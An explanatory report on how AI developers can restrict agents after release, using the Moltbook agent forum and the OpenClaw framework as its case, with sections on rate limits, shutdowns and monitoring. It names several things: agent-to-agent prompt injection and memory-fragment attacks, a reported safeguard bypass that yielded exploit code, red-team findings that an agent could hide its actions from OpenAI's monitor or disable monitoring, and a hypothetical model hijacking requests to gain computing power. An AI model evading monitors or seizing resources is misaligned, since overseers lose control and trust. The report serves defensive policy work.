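# How AI developers can restrict deployed agents after release, across many operators and platforms

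## Who can stop a deployed agent that has joined a network

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release it, but thousands of other people and firms run most of the agents. Since early 2026, some of these agents have also used shared sites, where they read and act on one another's messages. A developer that learns of harm from such agents can limit what its customers do with the model, withdraw their access, try to stop agents mid-task, retrain the model to refuse, or ask other companies to use controls the developer lacks. How far each measure reaches depends on who runs each part of the agent.

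Besides the developer, three parties each control part of a deployed agent. A cloud host serves the developer's model to its own customers and manages their accounts and billing. The operator sets up and runs the agent, and may be a large firm or one person with a spare computer. An agent platform is a site or service where agents run by different operators exchange messages. The agents that use it form an agent network.

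Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026, was the first agent platform to draw wide public attention. It resembles Reddit, with topic forums where agents post, comment and vote, but humans may only read. Most of its early members ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger.

### The parts of an agent and where they run

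OpenClaw is an agent framework, the program that calls the model, keeps the agent's memory and carries out its tool calls. Steinberger published it in November 2025 as a relay for WhatsApp messages. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that about ten weeks later, after volunteers had contributed to it, OpenClaw worked with 15 or more messaging services. It could also control a browser, run shell commands and operate smart-home devices. OpenClaw comes without a model. The operator installs it on a home computer or a rented server and supplies an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a model and identifies the account to bill. The model might be Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini.

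The core of the framework is the Gateway, a single long-running program that holds the connections to the model and to the messaging services. In the setup that OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes, the operating system restarts the Gateway if it stops. Plain text files on the same machine shape what the agent does. AGENTS.md contains its standing instructions, and IDENTITY.md contains its name and self-description. HEARTBEAT.md contains a checklist that the agent works through without a prompt from its owner, every 30 minutes by default or every hour for some Anthropic logins. Skills are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for particular jobs. The agent can also change its own configuration, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out, so its settings may later differ from the ones the operator chose.

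Memory, settings and session records stay on the operator's machine, according to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, while each message to a hosted model goes to the servers of the company that runs it. If the operator runs the model locally, the prompts stay on the operator's machine too. The platform has less access than the developer in one respect, since Moltbook receives posts and comments but can't read an agent's configuration files, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes.

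### How an agent joins Moltbook

Two days after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the joining procedure in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*.

1. The operator sends the agent a one-line message with a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's site, and asks it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent reads the file, which contains commands for saving it and three companion files to the operator's machine, and more commands for registering, reading, posting and opening new forums.
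3. The agent registers with a single request and receives a platform key. This key works only on Moltbook and is separate from the key that pays for the model.
4. The agent sends its operator a claim link, and the operator posts a tweet to prove ownership.
5. The agent adds a line to its own heartbeat checklist: if more than four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it.

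From then on, the operator doesn't need to do anything. At each visit, the agent downloads the current version of heartbeat.md and follows it, which usually means checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) shows from archived copies of the file that Moltbook shortened the interval between visits to 30 minutes on February 5. Agents may have visited less regularly than the file prescribes, since one analysis of early posts found no reliable four-hour rhythm.

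The fifth step gives the platform considerable power over machines it does not own. Willison remarked that operators had better hope the site's owner stayed honest and nobody broke in. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure that power by comparing activity before and after six changes to the instruction files. On February 8, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Posts fell 48 percent after a redesign of heartbeat.md around March 1. Mild advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. The exact sizes of these effects should be treated with some caution because the site's membership was changing fast (the number of new agents nearly tripled between the two February comparison periods). The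 direction is still plausible, because an agent that follows a downloaded checklist will act differently when the checklist changes.

### How many agents, and how many owners

Moltbook's homepage displayed 32,912 agents on January 30, and within days the site claimed 1.5 million, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Wiz, a cloud security firm that had gained access to the site's database, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a simple loop could create millions of them, and it had no way to tell an agent from a person using a script.

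Although the average was 88 agents per owner, the typical owner probably had only one. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected public data up to March 9, found 106,916 X accounts linked to an agent profile, and all but eight of those accounts had exactly one agent. Most likely, a few people registered agents in bulk and never claimed or used most of them. Counts of active agents are consistent with this explanation. *Governance by Design* (2026) reports about 90,704 active agents over a three-week period, and Zerhoudi and colleagues put the number on the busiest day, February 11, at 33,790. By June 2026 the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them as human-verified. The registration count is therefore close to useless for a developer that wants to know how many of its customers a restriction would affect.

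### The exposed database and the sale to Meta

Wiz obtained its numbers through a security hole. The code that Moltbook's site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the site's database. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read or change each row, but Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone on the internet could read and change its data. Schlicht had said publicly that an AI wrote all of the code.

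The database held every registered agent's platform key, which was enough to take over that agent's account. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. Wiz then found that it could also alter posts, and did so once as a test. An attacker could therefore have placed instructions in text that thousands of agents were about to read. Wiz first wrote to Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and he closed the last hole a little over three hours later. Moltbook also went offline for a time and reset all the platform keys.

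That reset did not revoke the OpenAI keys in the private messages. Only OpenAI or the account holder can do that, and until one of them does, anyone who copied a key can run a model at the account holder's expense.

On March 10, 2026, Meta bought Moltbook and moved its team into Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta trains its own models, so the developers whose models power Moltbook's agents now depend on a competitor for any measure that only the platform can take.

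### Which party can halt which part

The table lists the parts of an agent such as an OpenClaw member of Moltbook.

| Part | Where it runs | Who can halt it | What keeps running if only this part stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Servers of the developer or a cloud host | The developer for its own customers; the cloud host for its customers | The framework, its timer, its memory and all accounts, idle unless the operator has set up another model |
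| Local model | The operator's machine | The operator | The same |
| Agent framework | The operator's machine or a rented server | The operator, or the company that rents out the server | The platform account, earlier posts and every key, all still valid |
| Tools and outside services (email, messaging, payments) | Partly the operator's machine, partly the service's own servers | The operator; each service for its own accounts | The model, the framework and the remaining tools |
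| Platform account and platform key | The platform's servers | The platform | The agent and all its work elsewhere, with whatever it saved from the network |
| Platform instruction files | The platform's servers | The platform | Copies that agents saved when they joined |
| Credentials for other services | Stored by the operator; checked by the company that issued them | The issuing company or the account holder | Everything that does not need that credential |

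Only the operator can stop an entire agent, but there are many operators and they are often hard to reach. In data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, 71.1 percent of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography.

The developer directly controls only the first row of the table. That control is strong, because an agent cannot decide anything without a model, but it is easy to get around. If the operator has listed fallback models, the framework can switch to the next one when a developer revokes a key, as OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes. The agents on Moltbook also have other jobs, as personal assistants or coding agents, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares their visits to a programmer's time on a question-and-answer site. A developer that cuts off an agent for something it did on Moltbook therefore also stops its work for its owner. The platform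 can act more narrowly by closing one account, but it cannot delete what the agent has already written into its own memory.

The OpenClaw Foundation, the independent non-profit that looks after the OpenClaw framework, has very little power to stop agents that run on it. By default, each installation sends the foundation a daily update check with the software version and some facts about the computer. According to OpenClaw, the check includes no prompts, keys or model names, and the operator can turn it off. The foundation can publish a safer version, but the software's licence allows anyone to keep using an old one.

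### Reasons for and against limits

The strongest reason to keep agents off a network, or to limit what they do there, is that agents can pass instructions to one another. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents and found that about 18 percent contained language urging some action. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from posts and comments, and 48.4 percent led to clawhub.ai, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, where a reader can find new instructions and scripts to install. Much of this was automated spam, and the link count doesn't show how many skills were installed. But an agent's memory prolongs the danger. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Platformer, warned that an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory at different times and have the agent assemble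 them later. An operator could not detect such an attack by checking each post as it arrived.

Leaked credentials are the best-documented harm. Wiz found them in private messages, and Zerhoudi and colleagues also found API keys and login tokens in public posts. But these leaks are a weaker reason to limit agents' participation, because the company that issued a leaked key can revoke it without restricting the agent.

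A third concern is that many agents run on the same model and so share its faults. Platformer reported that many of Moltbook's agents run on Claude, which is known to drift into talk of consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. That would explain why the subject was so popular on the site. Willison found a post in which an agent said its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's copy protection, apparently only on Claude Opus 4.5. He suspected that Anthropic's content filter was the cause. Neither quirk did any damage. The worry is that a malicious post that deceives one copy of a model would deceive most of the others, whoever operates them. With 17,000 or 100,000 separate owners, only the developer is in a position to notice the pattern.

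But people also find such networks useful. Willison found "a ton of genuinely useful information" on Moltbook, including one agent's guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* uses OpenClaw and Moltbook as models for two platforms, ClawdLab and Beach.Science, where agents would do scientific work together. Moltbook also let researchers observe more than 100,000 agents outside a laboratory, in conditions that no developer had arranged.

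Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of authors on Moltbook never returned to their own threads and that 64.6 percent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. These figures suggest that owners would have lost little useful exchange if a developer had kept its agents off Moltbook in early 2026. They also weaken the fear of contagion somewhat, though less than it may seem, because an agent can act on a post without replying to it.

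Even if Moltbook performed poorly, a general rule against agent networks is still open to the objection that operators should be free to choose. They pay for the model and own the machine, and many of them connected an assistant to a forum out of curiosity and harmed nobody. The rule would restrict all of them because of a minority, and it would treat a well-run research platform the same as a site with an open database.

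## Preparing a response and choosing a restriction

A developer can respond to harm on an agent network in many ways without cutting off every customer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave the first full account of these responses in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model after release in response to a danger.

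They argue first that testing before release can't reveal every danger. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems and hostile users. Others arise later, when outsiders make a released model more capable by connecting it to tools or running it in an agent framework. Moltbook opened to agents whose models were already on sale, so the developers could not have tested those models there before release.

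O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages. During preparation, the developer lists possible threats, decides what will trigger a restriction and assigns responsibilities. During monitoring, it collects data on the model's use and separates real incidents from false alarms. In the execution stage, it contains the harm, for example by disabling an account, and then fixes the cause, which may require changing the model itself. During recovery, it restores service and reviews what went wrong. One team should be responsible for the whole process, probably a security operations centre, which monitors a company's systems around the clock.

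The framework applies only when the developer, or a company working with it, controls access to the model. It excludes models that anyone can download, because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions on them.

### Five classes of restriction

| Class | Options in the framework | Possible use against an agent network |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups; serve only those on a list | Block the accounts behind harmful agents |
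| Frequency | Cap prompts, tool calls, end users or applications | Slow down agents' reading and posting |
| Capabilities and features | Shorten the context window; reset sessions; stop customers from fine-tuning; filter outputs; remove a dangerous skill; limit autonomy | Block outputs that pass on harmful instructions; make agents wait for a person |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses; offer narrower versions of the model; limit tools | Forbid unattended visits to open networks |
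| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut its power; delete it; bar its return until an independent review | Stop every agent on the model, whether or not it uses the network |

A developer can combine these options and apply them by hand or automatically. Because any alarm system produces false alarms, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. Most incidents would therefore call for something between blocking a single account and full withdrawal. Some options in that range work much better on agents than others.

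### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make, or how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) they can use, in a given time. Large providers already have this technology, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) collects the limits they publish. Anthropic allows first-tier customers 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and fourth-tier customers 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. Providers use these limits to bill customers and share out capacity as well as to prevent abuse.

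An agent on Moltbook would need only a small part of that allowance. If it visited every 30 minutes and called the model 20 times per visit, it would make 40 calls an hour, while the first tier permits 3,000. Even if each call carried 15,000 tokens of instructions and history, so that only two calls fit into a minute, a visit would take ten minutes. A cap low enough to interfere with these visits would first stop coding assistants and customer-service systems, which call the model far more often. A cap would be more useful against an operator who runs hundreds of agents from one account.

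Moltbook's own limit on new agents worked much better because it counted posts and comments. A developer counts requests and tokens, which are a poor measure of how much an agent posts.

### Shorter sessions and smaller context windows

The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest shrinking it, or resetting a session after a set number of exchanges, so that the model can no longer use earlier material. Resets suit a chat service, where the developer stores the conversation. They have little effect on an OpenClaw agent, because its session records and memory are on the operator's machine and the framework can send them to the model again.

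A smaller context window is harder to avoid, since the developer's servers can reject any request that exceeds it. It would also hinder attacks that an agent has to assemble from fragments in its memory. But an agent framework can get around the limit by summarising old text until it fits. Honest customers would suffer more, because applications that send longer prompts would fail. People who use a model on large codebases or long contracts would lose the most.

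### Limits on tools and autonomy

Restricting tools deals with the danger more directly. An agent that reads a malicious post can do much less damage if it can't run commands, install skills or send email. But a model only writes a request for a tool, and the agent framework carries it out. The developer can turn off tools that run on its own servers, such as a hosted web search, but not an OpenClaw agent's command line, which runs on the operator's computer. Of the four providers that Ansari examined, only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox, where an agent's tools can run without affecting the rest of the system. The other three mostly told customers how to build one.

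A developer could stop its model from requesting any tools, but that would disable nearly every agent that runs on the model, including those that have never joined a network. Tool requests pass through the developer's servers as text, so a filter could instead block particular ones, such as a request to install a skill from an unknown source. Operators could disguise such requests, but most would have no reason to.

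Autonomy limits stop a model from setting itself new goals in a loop, or restrict it to answering questions instead of carrying out tasks. On an agent network, the most useful version would make an agent ask its operator before acting on another agent's message. Providers already sell approval steps of this kind. These steps make agents less useful to people who run them overnight or on long jobs, because those people are paying for unsupervised work. Operators who receive dozens of approval requests a day may also start accepting them unread. In an open-source framework, the operator can remove the step, so the developer can guarantee it only in its own products.

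### Allowlists

An allowlist names customers who keep their service when the developer restricts everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues have emergency services and energy companies in mind. The developer has to draw up the list beforehand, which requires knowing what its customers do. This is hard when a customer's application, built on the model, serves thousands of people the developer has never dealt with. Hobbyists and small research platforms would probably not be on the list, so they would bear most of the disruption.

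The exemption can also help an attacker. In a second scenario from the paper, people use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters, and the company withdraws its own model from everyone. It considers exempting its listed customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. The leak of API keys from Moltbook makes this worry realistic, since anyone who copied a listed customer's key would also get the exemption.

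### A scenario with a worldwide network of agents

The first scenario in *Deployment corrections* resembles the situation on agent networks today. After a long period of safe use, Company A raises the hourly limit on prompts that customers may send to its model. Until then, programs like Auto-GPT, an early agent framework, had to stop several minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, and start-ups sell them to ordinary customers.

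Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used agents running on the model to destabilise a small country's government. It also emerges that a worldwide network of these agents has been working together to obtain trade secrets about American computer chips, through cyberattacks, targeted phishing and data analysis. Nobody knows who is directing them. Company A's security team learns of this from the press and alerts the chief information security officer. The company has a plan ready for such a case and restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on an existing list. It notifies customers by email and on its developer site, and informs government agencies and other developers. Over the next several months it identifies the attackers and adds further restrictions, then lifts the cap.

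The cap works in this story because the agents have only one model to run on. Today a rate-limit error, like a revoked key, can make OpenClaw switch to a fallback model. Attackers could also divide their work among many accounts, each below the cap. Against people determined to steal trade secrets, the cap would probably give Company A a few extra hours.

The cap would work better against a fault in the model itself. If a malicious post deceives only one company's model, an agent that switches to a rival's model is out of danger, so the switch serves the developer's aim. The cap also slows operators who have not set up an alternative. A developer considering a cap should therefore first find out whether the danger comes from the model or from the people using it.

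### Which controls exist, and whom they stop

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assessed twenty controls on the use of released models. Six monitor use, seven verify what a system did, and seven enforce limits. Ansari compared each with the academic literature and with documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on May 22, 2026, then rated it on a four-point scale:

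1. A major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use.
2. The technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion.
3. Important parts are missing and need roughly five to ten years of research.
4. The control exists only as an academic idea.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. The sample is small, and one person made most of the judgements.

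Fifteen controls received the top rating, including all seven that enforce limits: access control, output filtering, geographic limits, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions, tool sandboxing, and suspension of a running deployment. The five that are not ready are for monitoring models or proving what they did. A developer therefore doesn't need to wait for new technology to restrict agents. But the top rating shows only that someone sells the basic technology, not whether it withstands attempts to get around it.

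Ansari rates the twenty controls against adversaries with low, medium and high resources in four roles: the model's developer, the company that runs it for others, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen controls are adequate against a user with low resources, six against one with medium resources, and three against one with high resources. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, and seventeen fail completely against one. Because retraining can remove a model's learned refusals, Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against anyone with medium resources who can retrain the model. Controls outside the model, such as account suspension, can survive retraining, though the ratings don't reflect this.

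A typical OpenClaw owner who pays for a hosted model has few resources, and these controls work best on such users. The same owner can avoid the controls by downloading an open-weight model. Ansari notes that no shared system monitors a model running on someone's own laptop. The figure of thirteen is therefore reassuring only while operators stay with hosted models.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

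Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both from every customer, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable for about 18 days. Developers have rarely shut off a leading commercial model after release.

The US government made the first decision, ordering Anthropic under export controls to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose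 to shut down access for everyone to comply, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the terms of O'Brien and colleagues, a restriction on some users became a full shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

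The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and reported that all could produce the same demonstration. If so, anyone willing to switch models could still get the same result during the suspension. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and it wrote the published account of the tests itself.

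Operators had no time to prepare. On June 12, Anthropic apologized to them, kept its other models available and promised to restore service as soon as possible. Neither of its two statements mentions refunds. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing a Forbes report, wrote that customers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 could get partial refunds, but warned that it had not confirmed this with Anthropic.

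Access came back in stages. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent in the middle of a long task can cope with this switch much more easily than with an error message, although a weaker model then does part of the work. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, but a narrow restriction on capabilities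 had replaced a complete shutdown.

Some limits on Fable 5 were unrelated to safety. When the model returned, subscribers on most paid plans could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and Anthropic gave no safety reason. From July 20 it cut the regular allowance by a third and kept the 50 percent rule for its Max and Team Premium plans, as The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported. Pro subscribers received a single $100 credit and then had to pay by use. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage. An agent slows down the same way whether its developer is containing an attack or saving computing power, so operators can know the reason only if the developer explains it.

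### What to settle before an incident

**Triggers.** A trigger should be something the developer can observe, and it should lead to a particular response. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer finds evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous version. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and several other companies proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. For agent networks, the scoring should also cover whether the method can spread from one agent to another without anyone looking for it.

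A response plan can let staff shut a model down without executive approval. In the paper's third scenario, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to gain computing power. When unsatisfactory answers exceed a set limit, an automatic safeguard cuts off all but essential users. By five o'clock the security team knows that something is tampering with requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without asking them, because the plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line may pull to stop the line. Giving more people this power makes a late response less likely but a needless shutdown more likely, so it is easier to justify letting them impose a temporary cap than a full withdrawal.

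**Fallback service.** Customers may fall back on an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such fallbacks wherever an interruption could cause serious harm, and to state that the developer may impose restrictions. An earlier model is a poor substitute if it has the same fault, so in the third scenario the company offers no older models until it knows whether they behave the same way.

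**Notice.** Developers should notify safety-critical customers first. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers, though an agent's owner may not read either for days. Anthropic's programming interface already marks refusals with a code that software can recognise, and an agent framework could use such a code to alert the owner. Keeping a restriction secret is risky for the developer. The day after Fable 5's launch, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Detailed notice could help an attacker avoid a filter, but a developer can announce a restriction without publishing how it works.

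**Conditions for restoring access.** O'Brien and colleagues ask for extensive testing before a model is restored, preferably with outside experts, and for a very high bar for restoring one that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. Contracts that guarantee a minimum of uninterrupted service should make an exception for such cases, so that penalties don't push the developer to bring back a dangerous model early. Agents that stopped because they had no model will restart with their old memory files, including any malicious instructions they picked up on a network. The developer can't delete those files, so it should also restore access to a small group of operators first and watch what their agents do.

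## Finding the agents that have joined a network

Before a developer can restrict the agents on a network such as Moltbook, it has to find them among its customers' agents. The platform has a list of its members but can't tell whose account pays for each agent's model. The developer can tell, but without the member list it has to work out from its own traffic which agents have joined.

### What the developer's servers receive

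A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent framework sends everything the model needs each time, including the agent's standing instructions, the recent history and the results of earlier tool calls. When an OpenClaw agent makes a scheduled visit to Moltbook, the exchange with the model runs roughly as follows.

1. The framework sends the heartbeat checklist, with the line about Moltbook that the agent added when it joined.
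2. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a written request to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server.
3. The framework fetches the file and sends its text to the model.
4. The model asks for the feed and perhaps writes a comment. Each of these requests contains Moltbook's web address.

A developer that serves its own model can search this text for the address. A tool call that posts to Moltbook is much better evidence that an agent has joined than a mention of the site, because a journalist who asks about Moltbook or a programmer who pastes in skill.md would mention it too. The developer also receives the time of each call and the API key, which can be traced to a billing account. Calls at regular intervals suggest that an agent is running unattended, but not that it has joined a network, because OpenClaw's heartbeat runs either way.

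A developer can see more when it supplies the agent framework as well as the model. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) studied customers of Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, using an automated pipeline meant to protect their privacy. More than 10 percent of users managed three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6 percent used skills. The paper also estimated how long the requested tasks would take an experienced person. A developer could count visits to agent networks in a similar way and learn how common they are before identifying anyone.

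### Gaps in the developer's view

Many operators sell products built on a model. If a company runs 5,000 customers' assistants through one API key, the developer sees one account. When some of those assistants join a network, the developer has to restrict the whole company or ask it to find them. Checking account holders' identities doesn't solve this. Ansari discusses proposals to make computing providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and notes that such checks suit large customers with long training jobs. Requests to a finished model are far smaller and more numerous, and programs generate many of them.

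Some business customers have no-retention contracts, under which the developer deletes prompts and outputs after processing them. An automatic filter can still examine the text during processing. But if the developer learns of a dangerous network a week later, it can't search these customers' earlier traffic for members.

Developers can also miss an agent that uses several models. An operator may assign routine heartbeats to a cheap model from one company and difficult work to a better model from another. The second company might receive only a request to summarise some text, with no sign of where it came from. An agent can also write a script that posts on a timer without calling a model. When a cloud host serves the model, the host, rather than the developer, has the logs.

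### METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring

A developer should find it easiest to monitor agents that its own staff run, since it controls the model, the accounts and most of the software. In 2026, outsiders examined how well OpenAI monitored its internal use of agents. They did not measure how much of its customers' traffic OpenAI monitors.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents, as the company presented it in March. After an agent's session ends, another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the agent's tool calls and reasoning. It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules and sends suspicious cases to people.

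From July 21 to August 11, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this system. They wanted to know what fraction of agents' model use OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable or get around the monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

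CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that researchers estimated only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, adds that this range applies to traffic through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and that the uncertainty was substantial in both directions. For internal Codex traffic, the figure was 99.2 percent. Eligible traffic is traffic the monitor could have reviewed, so these figures don't measure how many harmful actions it would have caught.

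The two researchers also found an exploit that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its recent actions from the monitor, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact sensitive information from the short public summary. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the test, so the estimates describe the system as of July 21.

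The difference between 99.2 percent and a range that starts at 75 percent suggests that coverage depends heavily on how an agent reaches the model. Codex is a single product that OpenAI builds, whereas any program can call an interface. Most agents on Moltbook resemble the programs that call an interface. A review at the end of a session would also work poorly for them, because an OpenClaw agent may run for months without an obvious end, and a harmful post would be public before the review began.

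### Telling scheduled agents from prompted ones

A developer that has found agents on a network still needs to know whether they acted on a schedule, without anyone's involvement, or whether their owners told them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to separate these two groups by timing alone. It disputes the assumption, made in some research on Moltbook, that people aren't involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) makes this assumption when it describes a site with no human users in the loop.

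Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person posts whenever that person chooses. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. For example, two agents might each post five times over 16 hours. If the first agent's intervals are 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours, its coefficient is about 0.04. If the second agent's intervals are 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the coefficient is about 1.4.

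Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first two weeks, but classified only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
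| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

By this measure, 15.3 percent of the classified agents were autonomous and 54.8 percent were under human influence. Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous to the first agent that posted about each. The themes included claims of consciousness, a joke religion called Crustafarianism, and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes four to people, mainly because the first agent to post about the theme did so irregularly or because the theme faded after an outage. A fifth, agents' fondness for the phrase "my human", came from Moltbook's own skill.md, which suggested the phrase. The evidence on the sixth, talk of a secret language, was mixed.

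Li also found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them on February 5. That was 32.4 percent of all the comments collected up to that day. The comments were posted by a script, and where two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, although their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which might point to several people.

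### How far to trust the timing test

Li had no information from owners about how they ran their agents, so could not check the labels directly. The main check uses an outage in early February, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every platform key. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as evidence that people returned first, which would support the labels.

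The 36.9 percent figure is out of date. It matches the first version of the paper, which Li finished on February 7 with data on 22,020 agents. In the revised data the share is 54.8 percent, so the contrast is smaller. The revised paper also gives the opposite account of the restart. It reports that autonomous agents rose from 9.2 percent of active authors before the outage to 47.9 percent between February 3 and 6, and attributes the rise to these agents resuming posting before people did. The two explanations can't both be right, but an owner had to step in either way because every agent needed a new key.

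The outage may also have distorted the measure. An agent that posted 21 times, every four hours except for one gap of 44 hours, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.45 and count as human-influenced, unless the analyst removed the gap. The procedure described in the first version of Li's paper uses all of an agent's intervals, with no step for removing gaps. Moltbook's change from four-hour to 30-minute visits on February 5 would have had a similar effect on agents that followed it.

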